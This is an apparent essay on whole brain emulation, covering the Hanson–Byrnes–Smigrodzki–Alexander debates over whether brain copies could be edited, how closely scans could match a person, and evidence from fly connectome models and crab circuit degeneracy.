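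A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a method that bypasses both cells and functions. Researchers would film a mouse continuously in a laboratory full of sensors, and train an artificial neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. The commenter says that, strictly speaking, this needs no neuroscience. But a network trained to match behaviour may not work internally as the brain does, so the result might be only a simulation. Its makers would understand it no better than Hanson's engineers understand their emulations.

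The evidence so far gives some support to each side. Modellers have tried and failed for decades to model the worm's 302 neurons, as Byrnes would expect. The Berkeley fly model fits Hanson's view better, since it produced a feeding response from a wiring map and one crude rule applied to every neuron, although its makers knew in advance which motor neuron ought to respond. Hanson's argument also doesn't depend on quick progress. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he allows up to a thousand years for researchers to understand individual brain cells in detail. But the longer they take, the more time neuroscientists have to work out what the brain's parts are for.

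### Whether the brain resembles old compiled code

Rafal Smigrodzki, who once worked on the genetics of brain wiring, argued with Hanson about the second premise on the extropy-chat mailing list in March and June 2016. Hanson began by saying that even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could take "an awful long time to figure out". Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, replied that this describes only part of the brain. He said that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled, with wiring that genes fix in detail, but that the cortex is modular and probably runs much the same learning procedure throughout. He compared the cortex to AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. A description of how AlphaGo learns would be many times shorter than a description of the trained program after millions of games.

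Hanson answered that even if most of the brain is made of simple parts, some small complicated parts might take a long time to replace. Smigrodzki agreed but thought the complicated parts don't matter for intelligence, because they "integrate information from your gut and tell the gut to move", while the cortex and some connected structures do the thinking. Smigrodzki guessed that the change from chimpanzee to human intelligence took as little as nine kilobytes of genetic code.

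That may be a good argument about building AI, where a designer can leave out the lower brain, but it is weaker when applied to editing people. The lower brain and the hypothalamus do much to regulate hunger, sleep, sexual desire and fear, so anyone who wanted to change what an emulation wants would probably have to deal with them. The AlphaGo comparison has a similar weakness. A short learning procedure makes it easier to train a new system, but an engineer who wanted to change one thing AlphaGo had learned would have to work with the long description of what it learned.

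In June the two argued about the comparison with financial software. Smigrodzki said that old programs come in many languages and structures, whereas human brains are minor variations on one theme. He added that whole sciences exist to describe the brain, while programs come with a few comments at best. Programmers also had to write the old financial code out in detail, but a brain organises itself from a small number of principles. An engineer who knew those principles, he argued, could build a generic human mind without decoding anyone's memories.

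Hanson replied that some software learns too, and that dozens of old statistical programs, supplied as object code, would be just as hard to generalise from as the financial ones. He told Smigrodzki that nobody knows that the brain has a small number of principles and a shared language, or that it is more modular than ordinary software.

Smigrodzki cited brain-machine interfaces as evidence that the brain is modular. With a few hundred electrodes and some software, researchers can read signals from the cortex and use them to move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum, the spinal cord and other structures that normally help control movement. He argued that if such crude equipment can separate one function from the rest, an operator who can read every cell should be able to do far better. He imagined emulations that keep their important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft". Hanson said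 that the interface was a single piece of evidence that did not show brains to be more modular than most software, and that the hope of easy modification sounded like wishful thinking. Hanson's argument is stronger, because reading a command as it leaves the cortex shows that the brain has usable outputs, but not that anyone could remove part of what produces the command and leave the rest working.

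Smigrodzki is more persuasive about speed. A scientist who alters a mouse to test an idea about its brain waits six months to two years for the result, while a programmer can change a line of code and see what happens in five minutes. Smigrodzki estimates that the difference in time and cost is about ten-thousandfold, and is pessimistic about neuroscience only until researchers can run brain circuits on computers, which an emulation would let them do. Hanson's premises could therefore all be true when the first emulation runs, and the third could become false soon afterwards. Fast experiments do not guarantee understanding, as the study of the games chip showed, but they would remove the delay that now holds brain science back most.

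Hanson also appealed to software rot, the tendency of large programs to become harder to change as programmers keep adding to them. He asked whether Smigrodzki really thought people could make an old system young again, since attempts to tidy one up without rewriting it have had limited success. In *The Age of Em*, he expects that emulations will likewise become inflexible with experience and have to retire within a few subjective centuries. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, he still holds that large programs inevitably rot, explains why, and discusses whether languages and companies do too.

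The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disagrees, pointing out that Hanson gives no mechanism for rot and that older programming languages often improve with age. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers and was still growing. Lemire accepts that any one change is more likely to cause trouble in a complex project, but thinks that programmers have learned to cope. This counts against a general law of rot, but it is weaker evidence about brains, because the Linux programmers have the source code and can ask one another what it does.

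The word "rot" also covers two different problems. A program rots when it becomes hard for programmers to change, and a mind ages when it becomes slow to learn. Programmers may struggle to change a program that adapts well while it runs, or easily change one that cannot learn at all. Evidence that old brains learn slowly therefore does not show that engineers could not edit them, and a young brain's ability to learn easily would not make it easier for an editor to understand.

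### Whether a limited set of tweaks would leave people human

Some reviewers of *The Age of Em* found it odd that its emulations stay so human. In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) accepts that nobody may understand brains well enough to redesign them, but argues that a few tweaks would be enough to make emulations "effectively inhuman". He compares someone making such tweaks to a person who knows no web programming but can still find out how to change a page's background colour.

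Many tweaks would copy the effects of psychiatric drugs, but Alexander gives reasons to expect them to be stronger. An emulation has no body for a drug to harm, and an operator could apply the effect to only one small region of the brain. Researchers could also test each tweak on thousands of copies and reload any that died, which is one way to find useful changes without understanding them.

In Alexander's main examples, employers might keep every worker on the simulated equivalent of a powerful stimulant and raise the dose whenever someone's mind wandered. They might also control the brain's reward centres directly, so that workers never wanted to think about anything but their task. Hanson himself suggests in the book that emulations might suppress their sexual desire, perhaps with a switch. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this.

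The objection exposes a gap in Hanson's argument. The third premise is that people can find only a limited number of useful changes, but the conclusion depends on how much difference those changes make. Changing a single setting that governs motivation could alter a person's life more than a hundred improvements to memory.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human traits exist because they work. Breaks make people more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who cultivate colleagues and understand office politics. Love and sex can help people form and keep relationships. So employers would do better to "repair, reform, and repurpose" what the brain already has than to strip it out. Hanson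 admits that the most competitive minds would not be exactly like today's, and offers no assurances about the long term.

This is a reasonable defence of the whole person as a worker over a career, but it fits less well with another part of *The Age of Em*, in which short-lived copies do most of the work. An operator makes such a copy at the start of the working day and ends or retires it by the close, and many of its tasks take about an hour. A copy that exists for an hour can do without rest, friends or a sense of where its career is going, so a tweak that would ruin someone's life over ten years might suit it well. The person it was copied from could remain as human as Hanson expects, while most of the minds at work at any given time were closer to what Alexander fears.

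Competition might also keep people looking for tweaks. One reader commented under Hanson's reply that a company would adopt any altered emulation that did the same work with 10% less computing power. Its developers could live on the licence fees, so many others would look for similar changes.

Caplan makes a related objection that involves no editing. He asks why employers would not simply copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that people today can still understand them by analogy with themselves. By Hanson's modest standard, emulations are human enough if what is known about humans still helps to predict what they will do. Alexander asks whether they can think about anything except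 work, so a population of obsessive workers could meet Hanson's standard without meeting Alexander's.

### What each side would have to show

To support the first premise, a team could build a model of a small animal from its wiring and measurements of each cell type, then stop adjusting it. The model would have to reproduce behaviours that the builders had not used to build it, and preferably had not known about, including some that develop over hours. For Byrnes's view to prevail, such models would have to keep failing until someone discovered what a missing component was for. Byrnes would also have to show that this knowledge is enough for redesign. An engineer who knows that certain cells release a hormone in pulses might be able to repair a model but not know how to improve it.

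To support Smigrodzki's claim about modularity, researchers would need to replace part of a working brain model with something simpler and show that the rest still learns and behaves normally, or clear the learned contents from a model of the cortex and retrain it from the start. Hanson would need to show that such replacements keep failing even when researchers understand the parts well, and that faster experiments do little to help. His forecast also depends on how long people can copy minds but not redesign them. If a few months of work on the first emulations revealed the brain's organisation, that period would be too brief to support the society he describes.

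The dispute with Alexander depends on how tweaked workers perform over different lengths of time. If copies with permanently heightened focus made more mistakes within a day, missed problems that others noticed, or worked badly in teams, employers would have reason to leave human nature mostly alone. If the harm appeared only after months, employers could avoid it by ending each copy before then.

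## How closely a scanned copy would match the original mind

Hanson and most of his critics argue about an emulation that works and is plainly a copy of one person. But any real scan would contain errors, and so would the rules that modellers added to it. Depending on those errors, the emulation might closely match the original mind, resemble a plausible but different person, or never function as a mind.

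### From a parts list to a particular person

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success as a ladder.

| Level | What the team has achieved |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | an inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | a detailed three-dimensional image of one whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | a match between every object in the scan and an entry in the parts list |
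| 3. Functional emulation | a running model with the basic activity of a brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Generic emulation | the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role | the ability to do a human job, or at the limit to convince people who knew the original |
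| 6b. Mind | conscious experience of the kind the original would have had |
| 6c. Personal identity | a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are only milestones, since no emulation is running at those stages. Sandberg and Bostrom set level 6 aside because its criteria are hard to test, and they are unsure how far achieving levels 4 and 5 would also achieve level 6. Whether a person survives as a copy is a separate question from how closely the copy matches the original.

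Level 4 is a generic emulation, and level 5 is an emulation of a particular person's brain. To build a generic emulation, modellers need typical human wiring and update rules that let the model learn whatever people can learn. They could pool data from many brains and fill gaps with averages. Averages would not reproduce an individual's memories and skills, which depend on how that person's connections differ from everyone else's. John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, thought modellers would need at least a network of spiking neurons with changeable synapses to capture what is specific to one brain. Other participants thought they would also need the ion channels and voltages along each cell's membrane.

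An emulation could reach a higher level without meeting every level below it. A model with one woman's exact wiring but no ability to learn might have her memories, as level 5 requires, yet fail level 4. A generic emulation might learn a job well enough to reach level 6a without resembling any particular person.

Level 5 is also a comparative standard, so its difficulty depends on how much individuals differ. Suppose researchers could express the difference between any two brains as a single distance, and the person most similar to the original is at distance D. A copy less than D/2 from the original would then be closer to the original than to anyone else. People's memories differ so much that D may be large, so a copy could meet the standard with errors that its family would notice at once. The requirement to keep most memories and skills is stricter.

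Among flies, D is much smaller but not zero. In a review of the field, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026, *Connectomes*) report that researchers searched the FlyWire map of one fly for the cell types identified in an earlier, partial map of another, and could not reliably find about a third of them. Some of the mismatch may come from how the first team divided cells into types, and some may be real variation between flies.

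### Tolerance, chaos and noise

A more demanding definition requires the copy to stay close to the original at every moment. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, receives inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It starts from nearly the same state as the original, X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, and receives the same inputs. It counts as a simulation if its outputs match within a tolerance and the gap |x(t) − X(t)| stays below ε₁. To count as an emulation, it must also have a rule F that is the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. This added requirement excludes models that get the right outputs only because G translates unrelated inner workings into them, as the trained translator did when a worm's wiring was used to make a fly's body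 walk.

No model of a chaotic system can meet this definition for long. In such a system a small gap grows roughly exponentially, as ε₂ · e^(λt), where λ sets the speed of growth. It therefore reaches the tolerance at about

t = (1/λ) · ln(ε₁/ε₂)

Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain is chaotic. If so, a model with a perfect rule for how the brain's state changes and a nearly perfect scan would still diverge from the original. For illustration, if the difference between the two grew tenfold every second, a scan a thousand times more accurate would extend the match by three seconds.

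A real brain would fail the same test if it could be returned to an earlier state and run again. It would take a different course because ion channels open and close partly at random, and a synapse only sometimes releases its transmitter when a spike arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the errors in the model and its parameters be smaller than the brain's own noise. In practice, nobody could then tell the copy's course from one the original might have taken. This is a more exact version of Joshua Grass's reply to the weather comparison.

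The softer standard works better over short periods than long ones, because error accumulates faster than noise. Noise pushes a quantity up about as often as down, so much of it cancels, while a mistake in a rule pushes the same way every time. After N independent steps, noise of size σ has moved the quantity by about σ√N, and a constant error of size b has moved it by bN. The error overtakes the noise after (σ/b)² steps. An error a hundredth the size of the noise would overtake it after 10,000 steps, or less than three hours at one step a second.

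Brains have processes that return some quantities toward their usual levels. For example, overactive neurons tend to become less excitable. A good model would include these processes, but none of them would restore a memory that a faulty learning rule had stored wrongly. A copy could therefore meet the noise standard throughout a conversation and still drift away from the original over a year.

### How much detail is enough

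Every model leaves out detail below some level. This is safe only when there is scale separation, meaning that the omitted detail doesn't affect how the modeled features change over time. For example, a model might summarize a brain's state by listing every cell's voltage and every synapse's strength. That summary is sufficient if any two brains that share it, and then receive the same inputs, continue to share it apart from noise.

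If two brains with the same summary can later behave differently, no rule based only on that summary can be right for both. Modellers could tune the rule to fit one brain, but the other's behaviour would depend on some detail they had left out. Sandberg and Bostrom say such a model could still be an interesting simulation of particular phenomena.

They suggest that the separation might lie at the synapse, or between single molecules and chemical concentrations. They think it less likely that modellers could treat whole minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, as units. The finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision is evidence against treating minicolumns as units, at least in the circuit studied. It does not show whether the neuron's own behaviour depends on smaller details.

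A summary may also be accurate enough for a minute but not for a day. Two synapses can have the same strength now but different amounts of a protein that determines whether they will strengthen after use. A model that records only strength would treat them alike, which would cause no error in the next few seconds but would by tomorrow. The slow chemical processes behind food aversion, which Byrnes describes, are one example. Evidence that simple neurons reproduce a quick reflex therefore does not show that they would reproduce a week of learning.

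### What scans capture and miss

The table compares the two main scanning methods, largely as Zanichelli and colleagues describe them.

| Property | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | yes | yes, in small samples |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | software infers it from the images, with some errors | labels can mark each kind |
| Receptor types | almost nothing | yes, for the proteins that technicians label |
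| Strength of a synapse | a rough guide from the number and size of contacts | a better guide if labels show the receptors |
| Electrical synapses | hard to find | visible with the right label |
| Neuromodulators | almost nothing | some of the receptors, but not how levels change |
| Learning rules | no | no |

In 2025 a team used LICONN, a method that expands tissue before imaging it, to trace neurons in mouse brain tissue about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. The method resolved details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, and it labelled several synapse proteins in the same sample. Its main weakness is speed. The team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. The fastest electron microscopes would need about 80 machine-years,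 but each costs millions of dollars. LICONN used a standard light microscope, which could be replaced with faster optics. Other researchers have labelled about 20 different proteins in expanded tissue, but only in samples far smaller than a whole brain.

Electrical synapses are channels that carry current directly from one cell to another across a gap about two nanometres wide. LICONN revealed such channels by labelling a protein that astrocytes, a kind of support cell, use to build them. Neurons mostly use a related protein, so mapping their electrical synapses would require another label.

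Synaptic strength is harder, because neither method measures it. It depends on how readily the sending cell releases its transmitter and on the number and types of receptors on the receiving cell. The Berkeley team multiplied the number of contacts by a constant, which is only a rough fix because the true relationship is probably not linear, according to Kyllmann and Keesey. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording from neurons in living animals, then labelling the receptors on the same neurons after death, to find the smallest set of markers that predicts what a synapse does.

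Neuromodulators change from minute to minute, so a scan could at best show their state at death. Researchers can track them in living brains with fluorescent sensors, but reliable sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators. Chemical surveys of the mouse brain have found 500 to 850 peptides (short chains of amino acids), about half of which belong to the classical families of signalling molecules.

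A destructive scan cannot show how a synapse changes with use, because it records the synapse only at the end. To work out the learning rule, researchers also need the synapse's earlier state and a record of what the cells did in between. A strong synapse may have been strong for decades or only since that morning, and several different rules could have produced it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a connectome to a satellite photograph of the Earth, when modellers need a video. Existing methods can hardly track changes in synapses in a living brain.

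Modellers of human brains would have to rely on data from other brains even more than modellers of mouse brains would. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once in patients, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation, and researchers cannot use optogenetics to test how one human cell affects another. A human emulation would therefore combine one person's brain structure with rules worked out in animals, tissue samples and other people. If the original person formed habits unusually quickly because their brain departed from those rules, the copy would probably lose that trait.

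### Models whose synapses never change

Many brain models leave out long-term learning, which avoids the need for the missing learning rules. Their synapses keep the strengths the modellers gave them, as in the Berkeley fly model. A human emulation built this way, with everything else right, could speak the original person's language, recognise their sister and describe their wedding, because these abilities depend on connections that existed before the scan. It could also follow a conversation while continuing activity among its neurons kept the subject in mind, but it would retain nothing of what it had heard once that activity moved on.

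People with severe damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories, are somewhat like the emulation. They can talk normally and recall their youth, but they forget a visitor minutes after the visit. Unlike the emulation, they can still improve at physical skills with practice.

The claim that such a model could match a person for minutes is an inference, because nobody has one to test. The match may be shorter if the model lacks even short-term changes in its synapses. Many synapses become stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds after they are used, and this may help people to keep things in mind. Modellers can include these brief changes without knowing the rules for lasting ones. Over months the mismatch would be obvious. The original would have learned new names, got over a quarrel and grown used to a new flat, while the copy would still find the flat unfamiliar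 each morning.

This limitation might matter less for the short-lived copies that Hanson and Shulman describe. An employer who ends each copy within the hour doesn't need it to remember anything the next day. But the copy would still have trouble with a long document if it forgot the first page before reaching the last.

Adding a slightly wrong learning rule creates a different problem, because the errors build up. Suppose a copy's synapses lose 1% more of what they have stored each day than the original's would. After a week the copy would have 93% of what the original would have kept, and the difference might escape notice. After 100 days it would have 37%. Experimenters also have little data to check such a rule against. The longest recordings of activity in a fly's brain last about 15 hours, whereas flies can live for 75 days.

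### How far wiring alone predicts activity

The fly's visual system is the subject of one of the most detailed tests of how well a wiring map predicts neural activity. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the circuits that detect motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They joined several partial reconstructions into one repeating pattern of 721 columns, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all cells of a type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers, consisting of a time constant and a resting voltage for each type and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types.

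The team found values for these numbers with the methods used to train AI networks. They showed the model film clips and adjusted the values until a second, smaller network could read the direction and speed of motion from the model's activity. They never fitted the model to recordings from real neurons. They trained 50 versions, chose the ten that did the task best, and compared them with the results of 26 earlier experiments on flies.

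Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types. The ten models together predicted all 32 correctly, and the best single model predicted 30. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells that real flies use to detect the direction of motion.

Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full wiring but set the unknown numbers at random, the models still predicted most preferences for light or dark but predicted direction preferences poorly. Predictions were also poor when they trained models built only from which types of cell connect to which, without the connections between individual cells.

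The wiring and the task together did not determine how every cell type behaved. The 50 models fell into three groups according to the behavior of a cell type called T4c, which preferred upward motion in one group, as it does in real flies, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so models with the direction reversed performed almost as well as correct ones. The reversal occurred because two cell types that feed into T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter could rule out the wrong groups by measuring T4c in a living fly, which would also settle how the two input types behave.

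A further simulation suggests that the approach works best when wiring is sparse or connection strengths are roughly known. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treated each as a brain with a known connectome, and tried to predict its activity from its wiring and task. When cells had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. With 80% of the connections it fell to 0.38, because many more unknown strengths had to be estimated. When the map also included a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely wired, which is encouraging, and better measurements of strength would help most where the wiring is dense.

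These results are impressive for a model that uses no recordings, but they concern a generic fly. The wiring was a composite, repeated across the eye, and the experiments used other flies. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation. In addition, the method requires a task that researchers can define, a limitation that *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, the 2024 paper on the Berkeley fly model, cites in favour of its own untrained approach. Motion detection is easy to define as a task, but nobody could define one for the synapses that store a particular person's memories of school.

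The alternative is to record from some of the neurons. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, theoretical work has established that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small share of the neurons can settle which one is right. A circuit of two cells that excite each other shows why. If a and b are their activities, and time is measured in units of the cells' own time constant,

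da/dt = −a + u·b,  db/dt = −b + v·a

The wiring map shows that the two cells connect to each other but does not give the strengths of those connections, u and v. After a brief input, activity eventually fades at the rate 1 − √(uv) if uv is below 1 and grows if uv is above 1, so the map does not show which will happen. A recording from the first cell alone shows how fast activity fades, which gives uv and therefore the rate of fading in the second cell. It does not give u and v separately, which would matter to anyone who wanted to change one of them.

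Newer models have made previously untested predictions. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a model based on the male fly's nerve cord, which modellers searched for cells that could produce a rhythm. The model predicted that a descending neuron called DNb08 would drive such cells. When experimenters switched on that neuron in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking. Kyllmann and Keesey still call such simulations "a twin of the wiring", because the simulations run under assumed rules and in a single bodily state.

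Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the main visual area of the mouse cortex. They combined wiring data with measurements of synapses and cells, and trained the model on recorded responses to brief images of moving stripes. It then responded realistically to natural scenes, which were not part of its training. Unlike the fly model, it needed recordings of activity. The team judged it by how each type of cell usually behaves. Neither this model nor the fly models have had to match one animal more closely than another.

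### What "approximate" could mean

In the most demanding sense, a copy matches the original if it falls within the person's own day-to-day variation. Researchers could test the original's memory, mood and judgement on several days before the scan, then see whether the copy's results on the same tests fall within that range. A copy could probably pass with scattered errors that have no common direction, such as a few missing synapses, or synapse strengths that are a little high in some places and a little low in others. Tracing software would cause errors of this sort. A fibre one millimetre long crosses about 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart, so even very rare mistakes will cut some fibres short. A few cuts might go unnoticed, but with many the copy would lose memories.

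Some errors would affect every cell of a given type in the same way, for example if modellers left out a receptor, set the level of a neuromodulator too low or made a learning rule slightly too slow. The copy would then be more like the original after years on a drug. It would keep its old memories and friends would recognise it, but it might be emotionally flatter, more anxious or slower to learn. Hanson's emulation that works like someone on mild drugs would fit this category. A copy with a faulty learning rule might at first differ from the original no more than the original varies from day to day, and reach this state only after months, as it formed more memories under the wrong rule.

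A copy would be more like a sibling if it kept the general organisation of the person's brain but lost what experience had added. This could happen even with an accurate map, if modellers gave every synapse between two types of cell the same strength, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly. The copy would then lose any memories that depend on differences among those synapses. The person's temperament might survive better, but that is uncertain too. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical mice in standard laboratory conditions still show stable differences in anxiety, exploration and sociability. A modeller who filled the gaps using the person's genome might therefore get no closer than an identical twin.

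If modellers had to generate most of the wiring from statistics, as the Fudan team did, the copy would at best be a generic human emulation, able to learn a language and a trade but no more like the scanned person than like anyone else.

The size of an error does not reliably predict which of these would result. In the two-cell circuit above, suppose the true strengths are both 0.95, so activity fades. If the modeller sets each 10% too high, their product rises above 1 and activity grows without limit, much as in a seizure. The modeller would see that immediately and lower the strengths. A slightly shorter temper or a month of missing memories would be far harder to detect, and since the scan destroys the brain, there would be no original to compare the copy with.

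## Why a copy that behaves correctly may respond wrongly to a change

When modellers lack a measurement of some setting in a brain, they can often choose a value that makes the model's activity look right. Usually many other values would work just as well, because many internal settings can produce the same activity or behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This may do no harm while an emulation runs normally, but two models that match at rest can react very differently to the same edit.

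### One rhythm from many circuits

The standard example is a small circuit that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three kinds of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order, and in lobsters the cycle repeats about every second and a half. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled this "pyloric rhythm" with three cells and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to override the receiving cell, and made five or six versions of each cell. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

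About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, and kept only the circuits that fell within the animals' range on all 15. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included every possible combination of cells, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in the living animal, so the rhythm does fix some settings.

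The simulations also produced the reverse case, in which circuits with identical synapses behaved differently because their cells differed. One circuit had a normal rhythm, while in another, two of the three cells were silent. A perfect map of the synapses and their strengths would therefore not have shown how each circuit would behave. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels. This is a problem for emulation because scans record synapses much better than ion channels.

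In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Measurements from crabs partly address this doubt. Marder (2023) reports in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that any one setting varies two- to sixfold between animals. That is far less than the hundredfold range in the models, but still a lot for circuits that do the same job.

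### Crabs that differ only under stress

At 11 °C, the usual temperature in Marder's laboratory, the circuits of all the crabs look normal. As researchers warm them from 7 °C to 23 °C, the rhythm speeds up, but the cells keep firing in the same order. At higher temperatures, the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* describes similar differences in living crabs, whose hearts and stomachs failed at different temperatures and recovered in different ways.

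An animal's history can also leave differences that stay hidden until the circuit is under stress. Circuits from crabs caught in 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal at 11 °C. At 31 °C, those from 2006 and 2016 had stopped working, but those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was unusually warm, still worked.

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, bathed 15 stomach circuits in fluids ranging from pH 5.5 (acid) to pH 10.4 (alkaline). All 15 had a rhythm at the normal pH of 7.8, and most kept it between pH 6.1 and 8.8. At pH 10.4, some still had a strong rhythm while others were slow and weak. These differences were partly predictable, because circuits that were slow at the normal pH tended to stay slow at the extremes. The team also tested 15 circuits that control the heart, which coped better than the stomach circuits with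 strong acid and worse with strong alkali, although the two kinds of circuit use nearly the same ion channel genes. A result from one circuit may therefore not hold for another in the same animal.

These experiments are stronger evidence against large edits than small ones, because the crabs responded alike over a wide range of conditions. This is probably partly because their ancestors lived through swings in temperature. In simulated neurons, random choices of how strongly each channel reacts to heat rarely preserve the rhythm, so Marder concludes that natural selection has favoured combinations that work together. Human ancestors never faced a change like halving the number of one receptor in one part of the brain. But the crab circuits also tolerated acidity well outside the range found in the sea, so brains may be robust to some changes that their ancestors never faced.

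### A worked example

Suppose a cell's output is its excitation minus its inhibition, and never falls below zero. A living cell has an output of 10. Model A reproduces this output with an excitation of 12 and an inhibition of 2, and model B with an excitation of 30 and an inhibition of 20.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 12 − 2 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Inhibition halved | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
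| Excitation halved | 6 − 2 = 4 | 15 − 20, so 0 |
| Excitation raised by 3 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 33 − 20 = 13 |

If the living cell is like A, a drug that halves its inhibition will hardly affect it. Simulating the same drug in model B would double the model's output, and halving B's excitation would silence it.

Fitting the models to the cell's normal output cannot separate them. A modeller who fits excitation E and inhibition I to an output of 10 would typically minimise the squared error

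C = (E − I − 10)²

The second derivatives of C form the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Its eigenvalues, 4 and 0, give the curvature of the cost in two directions. The error grows quickly when E rises and I falls by the same amount (curvature 4), but does not change when both rise by the same amount (curvature 0). The fit therefore fixes only the difference between E and I. Models A and B differ only along the flat direction, so they fit equally well. More recordings of normal output would measure the difference of 10 more precisely, but would not determine whether inhibition is 2 or 20.

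The last row of the table shows that some edits are safe anyway. Adding 3 units of excitation changes only the difference, which the modeller knows, so both models give the right answer.

One experiment on the living cell would also distinguish the models. With a normal output of 10, halving the inhibition raises the output to 10 + I/2, so the new output reveals I. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* mentions a similar test in real rhythmic circuits, where small injections of current shift the timing and the shift reveals how strongly the neurons are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings of undisturbed activity often cannot determine a model's parameters and that researchers need to disturb chosen neurons as well. For a human emulation, researchers would have to run these tests before the scan destroys the brain.

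### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Few real models have a direction as flat as the one in the example, but many have directions that are nearly flat. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and body clocks. None was a model of a neural circuit. The models had between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. For each one, the team measured how much its behaviour changed as the parameters θ moved away from their published values θ*. In simplified form, the measure was

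χ²(θ) = average of [(y(θ, t) − y(θ*, t)) / σ]²

where y is the amount of a molecule at time t, σ is that molecule's usual scale, and the average covers all molecules, conditions and times. The team calls a combination of parameters "stiff" if changing it alters χ² sharply and "sloppy" if changing it makes little difference.

All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the curvature in the stiffest direction was more than a million times that in the sloppiest. The distance parameters can move for a given change in behaviour depends on the square root of the curvature, so in those models they could move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Most directions mixed many parameters, so modellers could not simply ignore the unimportant parameters.

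A sloppy model can still predict the effects of some interventions. One of the 17 models describes how cells respond to growth factors. It has 48 parameters, which were fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model gave a precise forecast of how active one protein would be when a drug blocked part of the system. Experiments confirmed some forecasts of this kind. These forecasts worked because they depended on combinations of parameters that the data had fixed, as the safe edit does in the worked example.

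Gutenkunst and colleagues then considered measuring the parameters one by one. To match the fitted model's precision, researchers would have to measure all 24 parameters involved to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing a single one only to within a thousandfold range would probably make the forecast useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%.

An emulation built purely from a scan resembles the second case, because its makers would measure many settings directly, and one missing chemical could spoil a prediction even if the measured settings were accurate. Fitting the emulation to recordings would mainly help predict the effects of edits that depend on the same combinations of settings as the recorded activity. It could also make a wrong setting harder to notice, by adjusting other settings until the normal activity looked right.

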